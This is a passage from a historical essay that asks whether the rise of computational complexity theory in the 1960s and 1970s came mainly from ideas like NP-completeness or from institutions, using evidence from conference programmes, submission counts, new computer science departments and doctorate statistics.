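A theorem is more useful to its author when other people can check it, extend it or point out that it solves one of their problems. Among ten researchers there are 45 possible pairs, and among forty there are 780. Most pairs never work together, but the chance that someone can supply a missing step, as Lawler and Tarjan did for Karp, rises much faster than the number of people.

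Adrion traced the American theory community largely to four centres. By his account, the groups at Berkeley and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology grew out of mathematics, and those at Cornell and Illinois out of engineering. Their doctoral students founded or joined other departments and continued to work on their teachers' questions there. Meyer's students, for example, worked on circuits and hierarchies of complexity classes, so a graduate student at a university with no famous theorist could still work on a problem that people elsewhere cared about.

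The community remained small enough for people to keep in touch. Shortly before Adrion left the theory programme in 1978, he and a colleague paid for a commercial computer-network service, called Theorynet, to connect the whole community, including members in Australia. Theorists also moved between institutions. The National Research Council notes that several important theory papers began during visiting or short-term appointments, when their authors were free of the usual duties. It credits movement between companies and universities with giving theorists a common vocabulary.

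The field's size also let theorists set their own standards. Barnes said the field had grown out of mathematics but began around 1974 to develop its own research methods and sense of what was important. Before a field reaches that point, its members depend on outsiders to judge their work, as Cook had depended on Berkeley's mathematicians. Afterwards, they can referee one another's papers and recommend one another's students for jobs.

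This argument leaves the direction of cause unclear. A community may reach a useful size because departments and grants paid for its members, or because an exciting problem attracted them. Barnes's date is three years after Cook's theorem, and by then NP-completeness had already given theorists a strong shared sense of what mattered.

### Selecting ideas or multiplying them

The stronger of the two forms of the institutions-first view holds that institutions selected complexity theory over rival branches of equal merit. On this account, complexity theorists happened to hold influential posts early on, and they hired people like themselves, approved their proposals and accepted their papers, so a small lead became a large one. With different people in those posts, program semantics or automata theory might have become the centre of the subject.

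The moderate form of the argument gives ideas a larger role. It holds that institutions multiplied the effect of good ideas by giving more people the time, training and contacts to use them. On this account, NP-completeness would have impressed theorists anywhere, but without departments and conferences it would have produced a few admired papers instead of a large field. Frickel's remark that ideas are necessary but insufficient fits this form, since he never claims that the losing ideas were as good as the winning ones.

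| | Strong form | Moderate form |
|---|---|---|
| Timing | Complexity gains ground when its supporters gain control of posts, grants and conference programmes, whether or not they have new theorems | Theory as a whole grows before 1971 as posts multiply, and complexity grows fastest after Cook's theorem |
| Rival branches | Equally productive branches shrink if they have fewer people in influential posts | Most branches gain people while posts are plentiful, and those with the best new problems gain most |
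| Other countries | Countries with different people in charge favour different branches, even though everyone can read the same papers | Complexity attracts theorists in most countries but becomes a large field only where there are enough posts |

Someone who holds the ideas-first view would also expect complexity theory to gain ground after 1971, so that gain alone cannot support the moderate form of the institutional case. The two views differ most over places that had the ideas but few academic posts. If complexity theory flourished there too, institutions mattered less than the moderate form implies.

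Adrion's recollections count against one version of the strong form, in which NSF officers selected the topics. He said that up to 1978 money was fairly plentiful, good researchers could get it, and programme managers did not deliberately decide which topics people studied. His successor steered the programme towards cryptography, databases and other applications, and tightened funding for the work that FOCS and STOC published. Deliberate steering therefore came late and, at first, worked against the core of complexity theory. Reviewers and hiring committees could still have favoured complexity in the years before, because it was their own subject and they did not need direction from the NSF to prefer it.

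### Branches that faded in the same institutions

The main objection to the view that institutions drove the growth is that the departments, conferences and grants that supported complexity theory also supported branches that faded. Automata theory is the clearest example. The field's older conference had automata theory in its name until 1975. Yet by Adrion's account, the NSF's theory programme covered complexity and "a little bit of what's left of automata" when he arrived in 1976.

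This is a serious problem for the strong form. If early control of institutions decides which branch wins, automata theorists should have kept their lead. A defender can say that selection always produces losers, but must then name an advantage, other than better problems, that complexity theorists had and automata theorists lacked. It can't be legitimacy, because both groups proved theorems, or low cost, because both worked with pencil and paper.

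The objection barely weakens the moderate form, in which institutions can only multiply what a branch has to offer. Automata theory may have had fewer good questions left by the 1970s, partly because it had succeeded. According to the National Research Council, the theory's methods turned building a parser, the part of a compiler that analyses a program's grammar, from a job for a large team into a homework exercise. A branch can therefore lose researchers without having been a mistake, and "equal merit" in the strong form has to mean an equal supply of worthwhile open problems.

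But the moderate form survives the objection partly because its defenders can explain any outcome. If a branch grew, they can say it had good ideas, and if it faded, they can say its ideas had run out. Ben-David and Collins complained of this habit among historians of science, who assume that an idea with no successors must have had something wrong with it. A fair test would use judgements of each branch's promise that people made before they knew the outcome, or compare how the same ideas fared in countries with different institutions.

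## Conferences: did FOCS and STOC build a community or serve an existing one?

The FOCS and STOC programmes record who spoke, when and on what, before and after Cook's theorem, so they provide a check on both explanations that doesn't rely on anyone's memory. If the conferences built the theory community, they should have drawn in people with no earlier connection to one another. If they served an existing community, the same names should recur among the organisers and speakers, and the topics should have changed with the speakers' interests.

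### From circuits to complexity

A subcommittee of the American Institute of Electrical Engineers ran the first two symposia, in Chicago in 1960 and Detroit in 1961, as part of the National Electronics Conference. Many of the speakers wanted to use fewer components to build Boolean functions, which give a true or false output for each combination of true or false inputs. Engineers can usually build the same function in several ways. For example, "(A and B) or (A and not B)" always equals A, so a plain wire can replace a circuit of two "and" gates, an "or" gate and an inverter. Such savings are hard to see when there are dozens of inputs, and speakers proposed methods for finding them.

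The other main topic, according to Miller, was the finite automaton, which engineers used to design the control sections of computers. Here too they looked for simpler designs, with fewer internal states but the same behavior.

*Happy Fiftieth Birthday FOCS* (Lipton, 2009) lists the papers from two of the early meetings. Judging by the titles, nine of the 13 papers in 1963 were about circuits and four about automata and other abstract machines. In 1966, when the organisers changed the name to Switching and Automata Theory (SWAT), 14 of the 28 papers were still about circuits, but 11 were about automata and formal languages and two about complexity theory, including one by Cobham on recognising perfect squares. The division is rough, since Daniel Younger's method for analysing certain grammars in n³ steps, counted here under languages, could also count as complexity.

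By October 1969, 19 months before Cook presented his theorem, the programme opened with complexity. dblp's *10th SWAT 1969* begins with a paper on complexity classes by Allan Borodin, Robert Constable and John Hopcroft, followed by another from Constable. The 1971 symposium included Hopcroft and Karp's fast algorithm for pairing up the members of two groups and Robert Tarjan's method for exploring a network in time proportional to its size. Lipton finds that year's topics very close to those of 2009. Switching circuits had not quite disappeared by 1973, when the programme in dblp's *14th SWAT 1973* included a paper on preventing momentary errors in circuits when several inputs change at once.

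SWAT became FOCS in 1975, as the titles of its proceedings show. dblp's *15th SWAT 1974* lists the New Orleans volume as the 15th Annual Symposium on Switching and Automata Theory, and dblp's *16th FOCS 1975* lists the Berkeley volume of October 1975 as the 16th Annual Symposium on Foundations of Computer Science. Miller writes that the new name began with the sixteenth meeting, which is consistent with these titles, but also that the old name lasted through 1975, which is not.

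IEEE attributes the new name to the conference's "greatly increased breadth". Lipton remembers the business meeting at which members discussed it, and believes that Emily Friedman, who worked on languages and program structure, suggested "FOCS". In both 1966 and 1975 the organisers renamed the conference to fit what people were already presenting. The speakers therefore seem to have changed the conference's subject themselves, but the organisers had to allow it. Hartmanis and Stearns first presented complexity classes in 1964 at a meeting whose title was still about switching circuits, and a stricter committee could have rejected their work as off topic.

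### Patrick Fischer's committee

The ACM had allowed its members to form special interest groups since 1960. According to *Learning to Drive on the Wrong Side of the Road* (Bouma-Sims, 2021), a history thesis on why computing relies on conferences, a group had to begin as a committee, write bylaws and recruit until it had enough members and money. It then governed itself and managed its own finances, so it could start a conference without waiting for the whole society.

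Patrick Fischer founded the Special Interest Committee on Automata Theory and Computability in the late 1960s. He had written his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on the theory of computable functions, and had spoken at the 1963 switching-circuit symposium. *Patrick Fischer 1935-2011* (2011), an obituary on the blog Computational Complexity, says that he founded the committee because he saw that theoretical computer science was already growing.

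The committee's newsletter first appeared in April 1969 as *SICACT News*, with a C for "committee". According to SIGACT, that issue had a column by Fischer, a description of automata theory at the University of Illinois and a report on the previous year's SWAT, the IEEE meeting that the ACM's theorists evidently regarded as their own. The fourth issue announced that the ACM had approved the committee's promotion to a full group, SIGACT. The first STOC took place a month after the first issue, so its organisers were almost certainly still a committee, although Miller places the conference under the newly formed group. The A and C in SIGACT originally stood for "automata" and "computability", which the group later changed to "algorithms" and "computation".

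Miller says STOC was founded because SWAT had become hard to get into, and that it relieved some of the pressure. He gives no submission figures for SWAT, but STOC's figures fit his account, since theorists submitted 70 papers to its second meeting and the committee accepted 27. SWAT's subject matter may have been another reason. Half of its 1966 papers were about circuits and were of little use to someone working on grammars or the meaning of programs. The first STOC programme had almost nothing on circuit design, and the closest paper was probably Philip Spira's on the time needed to compute certain Boolean functions.

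STOC grew out of an existing network, at least among its leaders. Fischer chaired the first STOC, held at Marina del Rey on 5–7 May 1969, and the next four. The programme committee consisted of Michael Harrison, Robert Floyd, Hartmanis, Karp, Meyer and Jeffrey Ullman. Meyer had been Fischer's doctoral student at Harvard. dblp's *1st STOC 1969* lists Fischer, Harrison and Seymour Ginsburg as editors of the proceedings, and all three had published at the older symposium by 1966.

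### The programme in which Cook's paper appeared

The third STOC met at Shaker Heights, Ohio, in May 1971. SIGACT lists 23 papers with the opening lines of their abstracts, which is enough to sort them by subject. The table compares them with the papers from three earlier programmes, which are sorted by subject based on their titles.

| Subject | Symposium, 1963 | SWAT, 1966 | STOC, 1969 | STOC, 1971 |
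|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits and logic design | 9 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| Automata, formal languages and parsing | 4 | 11 | 17 | 11 |
| Meaning and structure of programs and data | 0 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Complexity and algorithms | 0 | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Other | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 13 | 28 | 31 | 23 |

Nearly half of the 23 papers in 1971 were about automata, languages and parsing. Three were about building parsers, including "The care and feeding of LR(k) grammars". Six were about complexity, counting generously to include one on the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply matrices, one on efficient and optimal algorithms, and one that classified computable functions by the programming languages able to express them. Only three papers, including Cook's, have "complexity" in the title.

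Cook's paper did not look like the beginning of a new field either. Its title, "The complexity of theorem-proving procedures", suggests a contribution to automated logic. The abstract is about tautologies, formulas that are true whatever values their variables take, rather than satisfiability. The two are closely connected, because a formula is a tautology exactly when no assignment of values makes its negation true. But an expert in scheduling or circuit layout could not have told from the title or abstract that the result concerned their work, a connection Karp made the following year.

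Complexity's share of the STOC programme fell from 10 of 31 papers in 1969 to 6 of 23 in 1971. The numbers are too small for the fall to mean much, but there is no sign that complexity was taking over the conference before Cook's theorem. This counts against the strong form of the institutions-first view, in which complexity theorists used their early hold on influential posts to favour their own subject. Hartmanis, Meyer and Karp all sat on the 1969 programme committee, yet about two-thirds of the papers it accepted were on other subjects.

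### Counting submissions

SIGACT's table of submissions starts in 1970 and has no entries for 1972 or 1973.

| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 70 | 27 | 39% |
| 1971 | 50 | 23 | 46% |
| 1974 | 95 | 35 | 37% |
| 1975 | 87 | 31 | 36% |
| 1976 | 83 | 30 | 36% |
| 1977 | 87 | 31 | 36% |
| 1978 | 120 | 38 | 32% |
| 1979 | 111 | 37 | 33% |
| 1980 | 125 | 47 | 38% |

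Submissions rose from 70 in 1970 to 125 in 1980, a compound average of 6.0 per cent a year. Measured from 1971, when there were 50 submissions, the average is 10.7 per cent. Submissions double in about twelve years at the first rate and in about seven at the second. Accepted papers grew by 5.7 per cent a year from 1970 and 8.3 per cent from 1971.

The choice of base year matters because 1971, the year of Cook's theorem, was also the lowest year in the table. Anyone measuring "growth since NP-completeness" would naturally start there, and would get a growth rate for submissions nearly twice as high as if they had started from 1970. Part of the rise after 1971 made up for the earlier drop from 70 submissions to 50.

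Submissions also grew unevenly between the end points. They nearly doubled from 1971 to 1974, as the ideas-first view would predict. They then fell slightly and were no higher in 1977 than in 1975, even though researchers were proving dozens of problems NP-complete in those years. In 1978 they rose by 38 per cent. Neither explanation predicts this pattern. The drop in 1971 is also hard for Miller's account to explain, since a backlog of good papers that SWAT had no room for should have kept submissions high for more than a year.

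The number of accepted papers mainly reflects how many places the organisers made available. STOC, the newer of the two conferences, had 31 papers at its first meeting and 37 at its eleventh, in 1979. Rejections grew faster, from 43 in 1970 to 78 in 1980. Some of the field's growth therefore led to more competition for places, and STOC became more selective.

Submissions are also an imperfect count of people. One theorist could submit three papers, and a deadline can prompt someone to write up a result they would otherwise have left unpublished. Doctorates are a better guide to how many people entered the field because they require a longer commitment.

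### A spring meeting and an autumn meeting

With STOC in the spring and SWAT in the autumn, theorists could respond to a result within months. Borodin's paper at the first STOC, in May 1969, contained what theorists now call the gap theorem, which shows that Hartmanis and Stearns's hierarchy theorems can fail badly without their technical condition. There are computable time limits t for which machines allowed 2ᵗ steps can solve nothing that machines allowed t steps cannot. The same holds for any other computable function in place of the exponential. In October, at SWAT, Constable presented a stronger version called the operator gap, in which the increase can depend on the whole function t, not just its value at each input.

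With only one meeting a year, Constable would have had to wait until 1970 or publish elsewhere. But Borodin had been a student at Cornell, where Constable taught, and the two presented a joint paper with Hopcroft at the same October meeting. In this case the conferences sped up publication for people who were already in contact. Johnson's lunch with Karp at IBM in 1972 is a better example of a conference creating a new connection.

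The two meetings also gave theorists a common standard. Each year a few committee members decided which results were interesting and which proofs were convincing enough, and they rejected more than half of the submissions. Miller recalls that the two conferences served the same researchers and that their committees overlapped heavily. The societies also cooperated, and a library record for IEEE Computer Society's *Annual Symposium on Switching & Automata Theory* (1972) lists SIGACT among the bodies behind the proceedings. STOC's organisers changed slowly. The editors of the *Proceedings of the 4th Annual ACM Symposium on Theory of Computing* (Fischer, Zeiger and colleagues, 1972) include Ullman, who was on the 1969 programme committee, Paul Zeiger, who spoke that year, and Arnold Rosenberg, another of Fischer's former students.

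A small, stable group of judges can hold a field together but also keep outsiders away. The programmes give some evidence of cohesion but do not show who gave up after a rejection. By the 1980s attendance had become a sign of membership. Johnson (1984), in *The genealogy of theoretical computer science*, included regular attendance at STOC and FOCS among the things that identified a theoretical computer scientist. The conferences may therefore have made it clearer who belonged to an existing network, even if they did not create it.

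### Why publish at a conference?

In computing, the conference paper is often the final version, whereas in most sciences a conference talk is a step towards a journal article. Bouma-Sims reports that slightly more than half of the nearly 4.9 million publications in dblp appeared in conference proceedings. He interviewed eight professors and read the early proceedings to find out how this came about.

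By his account, computing began with few researchers and fewer machines, so people had to travel to meet colleagues or see a computer. Many of the early speakers worked for companies, where a talk at a national conference counted for more than a journal article. When the field outgrew its journals, a special interest group could form one year and hold a conference the next, whereas the ACM needed several years to launch a specialised journal, partly because it sent every journal to all its members. Once a branch of computing was publishing its best work at conferences, its members had little reason to switch to journals.

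This account suits computing as a whole better than theory. Bouma-Sims notes that the *Journal of the ACM*, which had become the main journal for mathematical work on computing, had a queue of only three months at a time when other authors were competing for pages. A lack of journal space therefore did not drive theorists to conferences. His evidence about company researchers comes mostly from large general conferences with practical topics, although Hartmanis, Stearns and Karp all started out in company laboratories. His interviewees received their doctorates in 1980 or 1985, too late to remember how theorists chose where to publish in 1969.

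He also tests a rival explanation from Jonathan Grudin, who studies how people use computers. Grudin argued that word processing made it cheap to produce respectable proceedings before a conference began. That may be true of other branches of computer science in the 1980s, but theorists were already producing proceedings without it. STOC printed them from its first meeting, and Lipton describes SWAT papers of the same period as typed pages with the mathematical symbols written in by hand.

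Speed is a better explanation in their case. A conference gave a new result an audience within months, and the author could still publish it in a journal later. Lipton explains that authors called their conference papers "extended abstracts" or "preliminary versions" so that journals would accept the full version. Theorists in the 1970s therefore used conferences alongside journals, and one journal devoted a special issue to papers from the 1975 FOCS.

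According to Bouma-Sims, the IEEE Computer Society sold its proceedings energetically, and in 1973 it was advertising volumes going back to 1967. The ACM did less to sell its own, and the proceedings of its special interest groups went mainly to their members. Cook's paper appeared in an ACM volume, yet it was in a university course within months. This suggests that NP-completeness spread early on more through people who were at the meeting, or knew someone who was, than through libraries. If so, an existing network spread the idea in a way that printed proceedings alone could not have.

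### The IBM symposium of March 1972

Karp presented his list of NP-complete problems at a symposium at IBM's research centre in Yorktown Heights, New York, held on 20–22 March 1972, rather than at FOCS or STOC. The published volume, *Complexity of computer computations* (1972), lists three sponsors, none of them a professional society: the mathematics programme of the US Navy's Office of Naval Research, IBM World Trade Corporation and the mathematical sciences department of IBM Research. Its editors were Raymond Miller, who later wrote the history of FOCS, and James Thatcher, who had spoken at the first STOC.

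The symposium attracted 225 registrants. *Complexity of Computer Computations* (2005), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, compares this with attendance at FOCS and STOC in 2005 and describes the symposium as marking a shift away from logic, automata and grammars towards algorithms and complexity. Most registrants cannot have come because of NP-completeness, since Karp had not yet published his results. The first five papers in dblp's *Complexity of Computer Computations 1972* are all about how much computation is needed for algebra and arithmetic, such as evaluating polynomials and multiplying matrices. So complexity already had a sizeable audience before anyone outside a small circle knew how many problems were NP-complete. Some of the 225 may have been IBM staff who worked in the building, so the number may overstate how many theorists were willing to travel.

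This audience gathered before it had agreed on what it was studying. In *B74-1 Complexity of Computer Computations*, a review of the proceedings, Rice (1974) reports that the closing panel could not agree on the field's name or content. The suggested names included "computational complexity", "computability", "theory of algorithms" and "concrete computational complexity". Rice thought the 14 papers marked out the field well enough.

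The symposium is mixed evidence for the institutions-first view. A company and a military funder could assemble the audience Karp needed without FOCS or STOC, so the two annual conferences were not the only way to bring theorists together. But the organisers could draw on people who had been meeting at those conferences for years, and theorists could meet again at STOC in Denver six weeks later. A single symposium would not have given Karp's listeners a regular place to present the reductions they went home to work on.

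### Testing the question with citations and co-authors

The programmes suggest that the conferences served an existing community, at least at first. STOC's organisers came from the older symposium, and complexity was already on the programmes before 1971. The programmes cannot show whether people worked together more because they met, but records of citations and joint papers from before and after 1969 could.

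Forty people wrote the papers at the first STOC in 1969, and at least seven of them also wrote for SWAT, the older conference. Stearns, Sheila Greibach, A. J. Korenjak and Stephen Cole had papers there in 1966, and Stearns had another in October 1969, as did Borodin, Daniel Rosenkrantz and Michael Fischer. A search of all the SWAT programmes from the 1960s would probably find more. If most of the others had already published in theory journals, STOC was serving people already in the field. If they were new and stayed, STOC may have recruited them, or it may only have given graduates of the new departments a place to present their work.

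A historian could then look for pairs of theorists from different universities who wrote their first joint paper after speaking at the same meeting. To tell whether the meeting made a difference, the historian would have to compare them with similar pairs who had not spoken at the same meeting. The comparison would have to exclude teachers and their students, who would have worked together anyway. Johnson's genealogy of the field would help to identify them. Bouma-Sims cites a 2011 network analysis by Pham, Klamma and Jarke, which concluded that conferences form social structures that shape what computer scientists know. The method therefore exists, although a study of the 1960s would have far fewer papers to analyze.

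Citations would show whether theorists began to use work from outside their own laboratories. If STOC built the community, citations of outside work should have risen after 1969, and faster in the subjects STOC covered than in branches of computing that gained no new conference that year. A similar rise in all branches would suggest shared causes, such as new departments and more money. If theorists were already citing one another widely in the mid-1960s, the community was older than STOC.

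Even complete records of this kind would omit part of what happened. Lists of registrants would be more useful than lists of speakers, because the programme does not include a student like Johnson, who came to Yorktown Heights in 1972 to listen.

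## Departments and jobs: did new posts draw people into theory?

Theorists could present their work at FOCS and STOC, but they also needed jobs. If new university posts drew people into theory, departments should have been hiring and training theorists before Cook's theorem in 1971, and some of the recruits should have come from fields where jobs were scarcer. If the ideas drew them in, more students should have chosen theory after Cook's and Karp's papers appeared.

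### The first departments

Of six leading early departments, only Cornell's clearly began with theorists in charge.

| University | Beginning | Early leaders and theorists |
|---|---|---|
| Purdue | 1962 | Samuel Conte was chairman by 1969, when logic and automata formed one of the main areas of the master's degree |
| Stanford | Mid-1960s | George Forsythe, a numerical analyst, built the department; the theorists Robert Floyd and Donald Knuth were there by 1970 |
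| Carnegie | Mid-1960s | Alan Perlis, who worked on programming languages, was head |
| Cornell | 1965 | Hartmanis and Patrick Fischer, both theorists |
| Toronto | A graduate department first, then an undergraduate one in about 1969 | Two physicists, Kelly Gotlieb and Pat Hume, and then Tom Hull as chairman; the theorists Borodin and Cook arrived in 1969 and 1970 |
| Berkeley | Late 1960s | Manuel Blum, Michael Harrison, Eugene Lawler and, from 1968, Karp |

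Cook told Frana that many early departments were strong in numerical analysis, the study of methods for approximating solutions to problems such as differential equations. This part of computing was already familiar in universities because physicists and engineers needed it. Theorists usually joined departments that people from other subjects had set up.

A department's founder had a good deal of freedom in choosing whom to recruit. A speaker on Web of Stories, an archive of recorded recollections, remembers Forsythe inviting everyone he thought best in the new field to come to Stanford. Forsythe had little money, but the provost, Albert Bowker, supported and advised him. With a less interested provost, the same effort might have produced a computer centre but no department.

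Berkeley's new department drew Karp out of industry. He had gone to IBM in 1959 because there was no academic career in computer science, according to the Simons Foundation's *Science Lives* (2013). He told Christos Papadimitriou, in his *A. M. Turing Award Oral History Interview*, that he felt ready to leave when he heard Berkeley was setting up a department. Harrison telephoned him to praise California and the revolutionary mood on campus, and Karp also wanted to teach more. These reasons had little to do with complexity theory, but the move put him at the same university as Cook for two years.

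Karp's post at Berkeley later kept him from his research. The university had two groups of computer scientists who were bitter rivals, an older one of 12 to 15 people in electrical engineering and a small department in the College of Letters and Science. It merged them into one division and made Karp its head. The Computing Research Association dates the merger to the 1973–74 academic year. Karp recalled making no progress on theory for a couple of years, and by the time he stepped down, other people's techniques for proving problems NP-complete had moved well beyond his own. A new department could therefore take a leading theorist away from theory, at least for a while, although enough other people were working on NP-completeness by then for it to keep spreading.

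### Centres with and without departments

Adrion told Aspray whom he associated with each of the four centres whose students staffed later departments: Meyer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Hartmanis and Hopcroft at Cornell, Karp, Blum and Harrison at Berkeley, and David Muller at Illinois. The engineers among them had mostly come from communications and control theory and were interested in turning automata into working circuits. The mathematicians preferred to study languages and arrange them in hierarchies. A later department that hired from one of these centres was also choosing between these approaches.

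Borodin's hiring fits this account. He trained at Cornell and went to Toronto, where a year later he was working across the hall from Cook. When Frana asked Cook whether his students had formed clusters, Cook said they had all gone to different places. Cook's first student, Walter Savitch, had studied with him at Berkeley and went to the University of California, San Diego.

Adrion also said that people who earned doctorates in the early 1960s founded many of the later departments. Few, if any, of them can have been computer scientists by training, because American universities awarded only 19 doctorates in computer science in 1966, according to the National Science Foundation's *Computer sciences degrees awarded, by degree level and sex of recipient*. The founders must mostly have held degrees in mathematics, engineering or physics. A theorist may not be identifiable from the official category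 of a degree. Adrion, for example, wrote a dissertation in theoretical computer science but received a doctorate in electrical engineering.

He admitted that he knew the engineering side best and could not really remember how theory at MIT began. His list leaves out Harvard, which trained both Cook and Meyer without having a computer science department. Cook enrolled in mathematics there and found his adviser, the logician Hao Wang, in applied physics. Harvard Magazine's *Computer science at Harvard in the 1960s and 1970s* says that Harvard's computer scientists mostly took degrees in applied mathematics, mathematics or physics. Its author joined the faculty in 1974. When he proposed an undergraduate degree in computer science in 1978, a senior mechanical engineer objected that Harvard had never offered one in automotive science. His proposal succeeded in 1982, after he had tenure. Princeton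 created its department only in 1985, according to Princeton University's *Princeton CS* (2015).

A university could therefore train an important theorist without a department, but keeping theorists in academic life was harder. Cook named two writers who had influenced him as a student, and neither stayed in a university. Cobham wrote a thesis at Harvard, skipped a remaining requirement for the doctorate, and went to IBM. James Bennett, whose thesis Cook associated with Princeton, left academic life as soon as he had his degree. Cook did not say why they left. Cobham kept doing research at IBM, but neither man trained doctoral students as Hartmanis and Meyer soon did.

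### More students than teachers

American universities produced computer science graduates much faster than they produced people qualified to teach them. In the table below, the third column of figures divides each year's bachelor's degrees by that year's doctorates, and the last column divides them by all doctorates awarded since 1966. Both are calculated from National Science Foundation figures.

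| Year | Bachelor's degrees | Doctorates | Bachelor's degrees per new doctorate | Doctorates since 1966 | Bachelor's degrees per doctorate since 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 459 | 36 | 13 | 93 | 4.9 |
| 1970 | 1,544 | 107 | 14 | 264 | 5.8 |
| 1973 | 4,305 | 196 | 22 | 755 | 5.7 |
| 1976 | 5,664 | 244 | 23 | 1,410 | 4.0 |
| 1980 | 11,213 | 218 | 51 | 2,250 | 5.0 |

The number of new bachelor's degrees for every doctorate awarded since 1966 was slightly lower in 1980 than in 1970. Earlier doctorates count because professors teach for decades, so a department in 1980 could also employ people who had earned theirs in 1970. The ratio of new bachelor's degrees to new doctorates alone rose from 14 to 51 over the same period, which makes it look as if the shortage of teachers steadily worsened.

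Growth rates give a better idea of when departments had trouble hiring. Class sizes stay the same only if the number of teachers grows as fast as the number of students. In 1970 bachelor's degrees rose by 65 per cent. In 1976 they rose by 12 per cent, while that year's new doctorates added 21 per cent to the total awarded since 1966, so the supply of potential teachers was catching up. The two rates were about equal in 1978. In 1980 bachelor's degrees rose by 28 per cent and the pool of doctorates by only 11 per cent. These figures suggest a severe shortage of teachers in the late 1960s, some relief in the mid-1970s and a second shortage at the end of the decade.

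The calculation leaves out people who earned doctorates before 1966 and people who came from other subjects. It also counts everyone with a doctorate as a possible teacher, although many went into industry. The National Academies' *Computing the Future*, a report on American computer science from the early 1990s, found that 43 per cent of new doctorates in 1989 planned to take permanent academic jobs and 29 per cent to go into industry. If the academic share was similar in 1980, that year's 218 doctorates supplied about 94 teachers nationwide.

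Planners had foreseen the first shortage. In July 1969 the National Academy of Sciences held a meeting on computing education in Annapolis. Perlis sent the invitations, and the list of attendees includes Hartmanis and Forsythe. The meeting's draft *Report of the Conference on Computer Science Education* (1969) includes an estimate by Perlis's committee that the computer industry would take in about 100,000 people a year. If one in a hundred ought to have a doctorate, universities should have been awarding 1,000 a year. The committee thought they could reach at most about 300 a year by 1975, and noted that output seemed to double every two years. Output did double from 1969 to 1971, from 64 to 128, but then grew more slowly. Universities awarded 213 doctorates in 1975 and did not reach 300 until 1985. The committee's target of 15,000 bachelor's degrees a year looked just as ambitious, but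 universities passed it in 1981.

In *Computer Manpower*, Kent Curtis, an NSF official who had managed the agency's early theory grants, examined degrees, salaries and unemployment. He concluded that there was a shortage of trained people and that it would last for the foreseeable future. In *The 1981, 1986, and 1990 Long Term Plans*, Purdue University's computer science department predicted in 1981 that the severe shortage of people with doctorates would continue throughout the decade and that many departments would no longer function in research.

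### Did departments want theorists?

A shortage of teachers does not by itself favour theory. The Annapolis report lists twelve areas that one committee considered essential for undergraduates. They include physics, hardware technology, logic design, compilers and systems programming, but not automata theory or complexity. The committee also wanted students to spend a good deal of time in laboratories working on real systems. A department that hired only to teach these subjects would have looked for people who could build software.

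Purdue gave theory a larger place. In the same report, its description of its master's degree lists logic and automata alongside numerical analysis and systems. A department that made theory one of its main subjects needed someone to teach it every year, whatever was happening in research. Purdue was also too short of staff to encourage master's students to write theses, so its teachers may have had little time for research of any kind.

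Theorists could also fill posts unrelated to theory. Cook taught first-year programming at Berkeley and Toronto, along with logic and graduate courses on complexity. Since people who could build systems were scarce, a department with hundreds of programming students might have hired a theorist simply because one had applied. Growing undergraduate enrollment would then have paid for research in complexity.

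This explanation is plausible for the late 1960s and the end of the 1970s, when student numbers were growing fastest. It is less plausible for the middle of the decade, when departments could be choosier and NP-completeness was already well known. If departments kept hiring theorists in those years, it was probably for their research.

### Theory's share of new doctorates

The total number of doctorates does not show whether theory gained on other branches of computing. The best source on this is the Taulbee Survey, named after Orrin Taulbee of the University of Pittsburgh, who ran it until 1984. According to the Computing Research Association's page *The CRA Taulbee Survey*, it began in 1974, with annual figures going back to 1970. The report for 1975–76, *Production and employment of Ph.D.'s in computer science*, covers graduate students and staff at 60 departments and divides the degrees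 those departments awarded by speciality.

If theory's share of doctorates was already high around 1970 and stayed level, new posts probably drew more people into the field than NP-completeness did. A rise starting around the middle of the decade would suggest that NP-completeness mattered more. The comparison is weak because the survey starts in 1970 and so covers only one year before Cook's theorem, which is too little to show a trend.

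The number of new theorists was small on any reasonable assumption. The 244 doctorates of 1976 averaged about four for each of the 60 departments surveyed. Even if a quarter were in theory, the average department would have produced only about one theorist that year. With numbers this small, one productive adviser could noticeably change the national total. Adrion remembered Blum in particular for producing one excellent student after another.

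A count by thesis subject also has errors in both directions. Some theorists took their doctorates in mathematics or electrical engineering departments, as Adrion did, and a survey of computer science departments may have missed them. *Computing the Future* notes that one national count of doctorates has a category called "computing theory and practice", which statisticians often list under mathematics. Others left the field after a few years. Adrion said that theorists quite often moved into systems research later in their careers, though they still did some theory and trained students in it. A theorist hired by a department in 1970 might therefore have been working mainly on databases ten years later.

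### Mathematicians looking for work

New mathematics PhDs faced a much weaker American academic job market after about 1970, just as computer science departments were expanding. Mathematicians may then have done what Ben-David and Collins described in psychology, leaving a crowded field for an emptier one and bringing their methods with them. Theory would have been the obvious choice because they already knew how to prove theorems.

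Computer science departments hired people trained in other fields. *Production and Utilization of Computer Manpower in U. S. Higher Education* (Hamblen, 1972) used three surveys by the Southern Regional Education Board, which found that the number of degree programmes in computing doubled between 1966–67 and 1969–70. Only half of the staff in departments with such programmes had doctorates, and only half of those doctorates were in computer science, so about one teacher in four had a doctorate in another field.

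Departments had little choice but to hire people without computer science doctorates. Perlis's committee in Annapolis based its costs on a national teaching staff of about 1,500. Universities had awarded only 157 doctorates in computer science from 1966 to 1969, enough to fill about a tenth of those posts even if all the graduates had gone into teaching. Another paper from the meeting recommended "retreading" recent doctorates from other fields as programmers, researchers and computer science teachers. It dealt mainly with physicists but suggested that the same might apply to mathematicians. The main advantage was speed, and the main disadvantage was that people with doctorates would expect larger salaries while retraining than graduate students would.

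However, most of this evidence comes from before the slump in mathematics. Hamblen's surveys end in 1969–70, and the Annapolis meeting took place in 1969. Hartmanis had left mathematics in the 1950s for a job in industry. Karp could have looked for a post in a mathematics department, but he was reluctant to take one and chose IBM instead. The migration began before the slump, because computer science had more posts than qualified people. Unemployment among mathematicians may have added to it after 1970.

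Mathematicians who moved into computing did not necessarily become theorists. Many early departments wanted numerical analysts, and a mathematician who already worked on differential equations could become one without changing subject. Someone trained in algebra or logic was better prepared for automata and complexity. Cook had such training, and Adrion describes theory at Berkeley and MIT as an outgrowth of mathematics, which suggests that Cook was not unusual.

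A better test would be to record the doctoral subject, doctoral date and any earlier publications of each speaker at FOCS and STOC in the 1970s. If the slump pushed mathematicians into theory, a growing number of speakers should have taken doctorates around 1970, published first in another part of mathematics and then switched. People like Cook, who came from mathematics but wrote his thesis on the complexity of multiplication, should not count as migrants, because they were already complexity theorists before there was an obvious department for them.

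### Cook's move to Toronto

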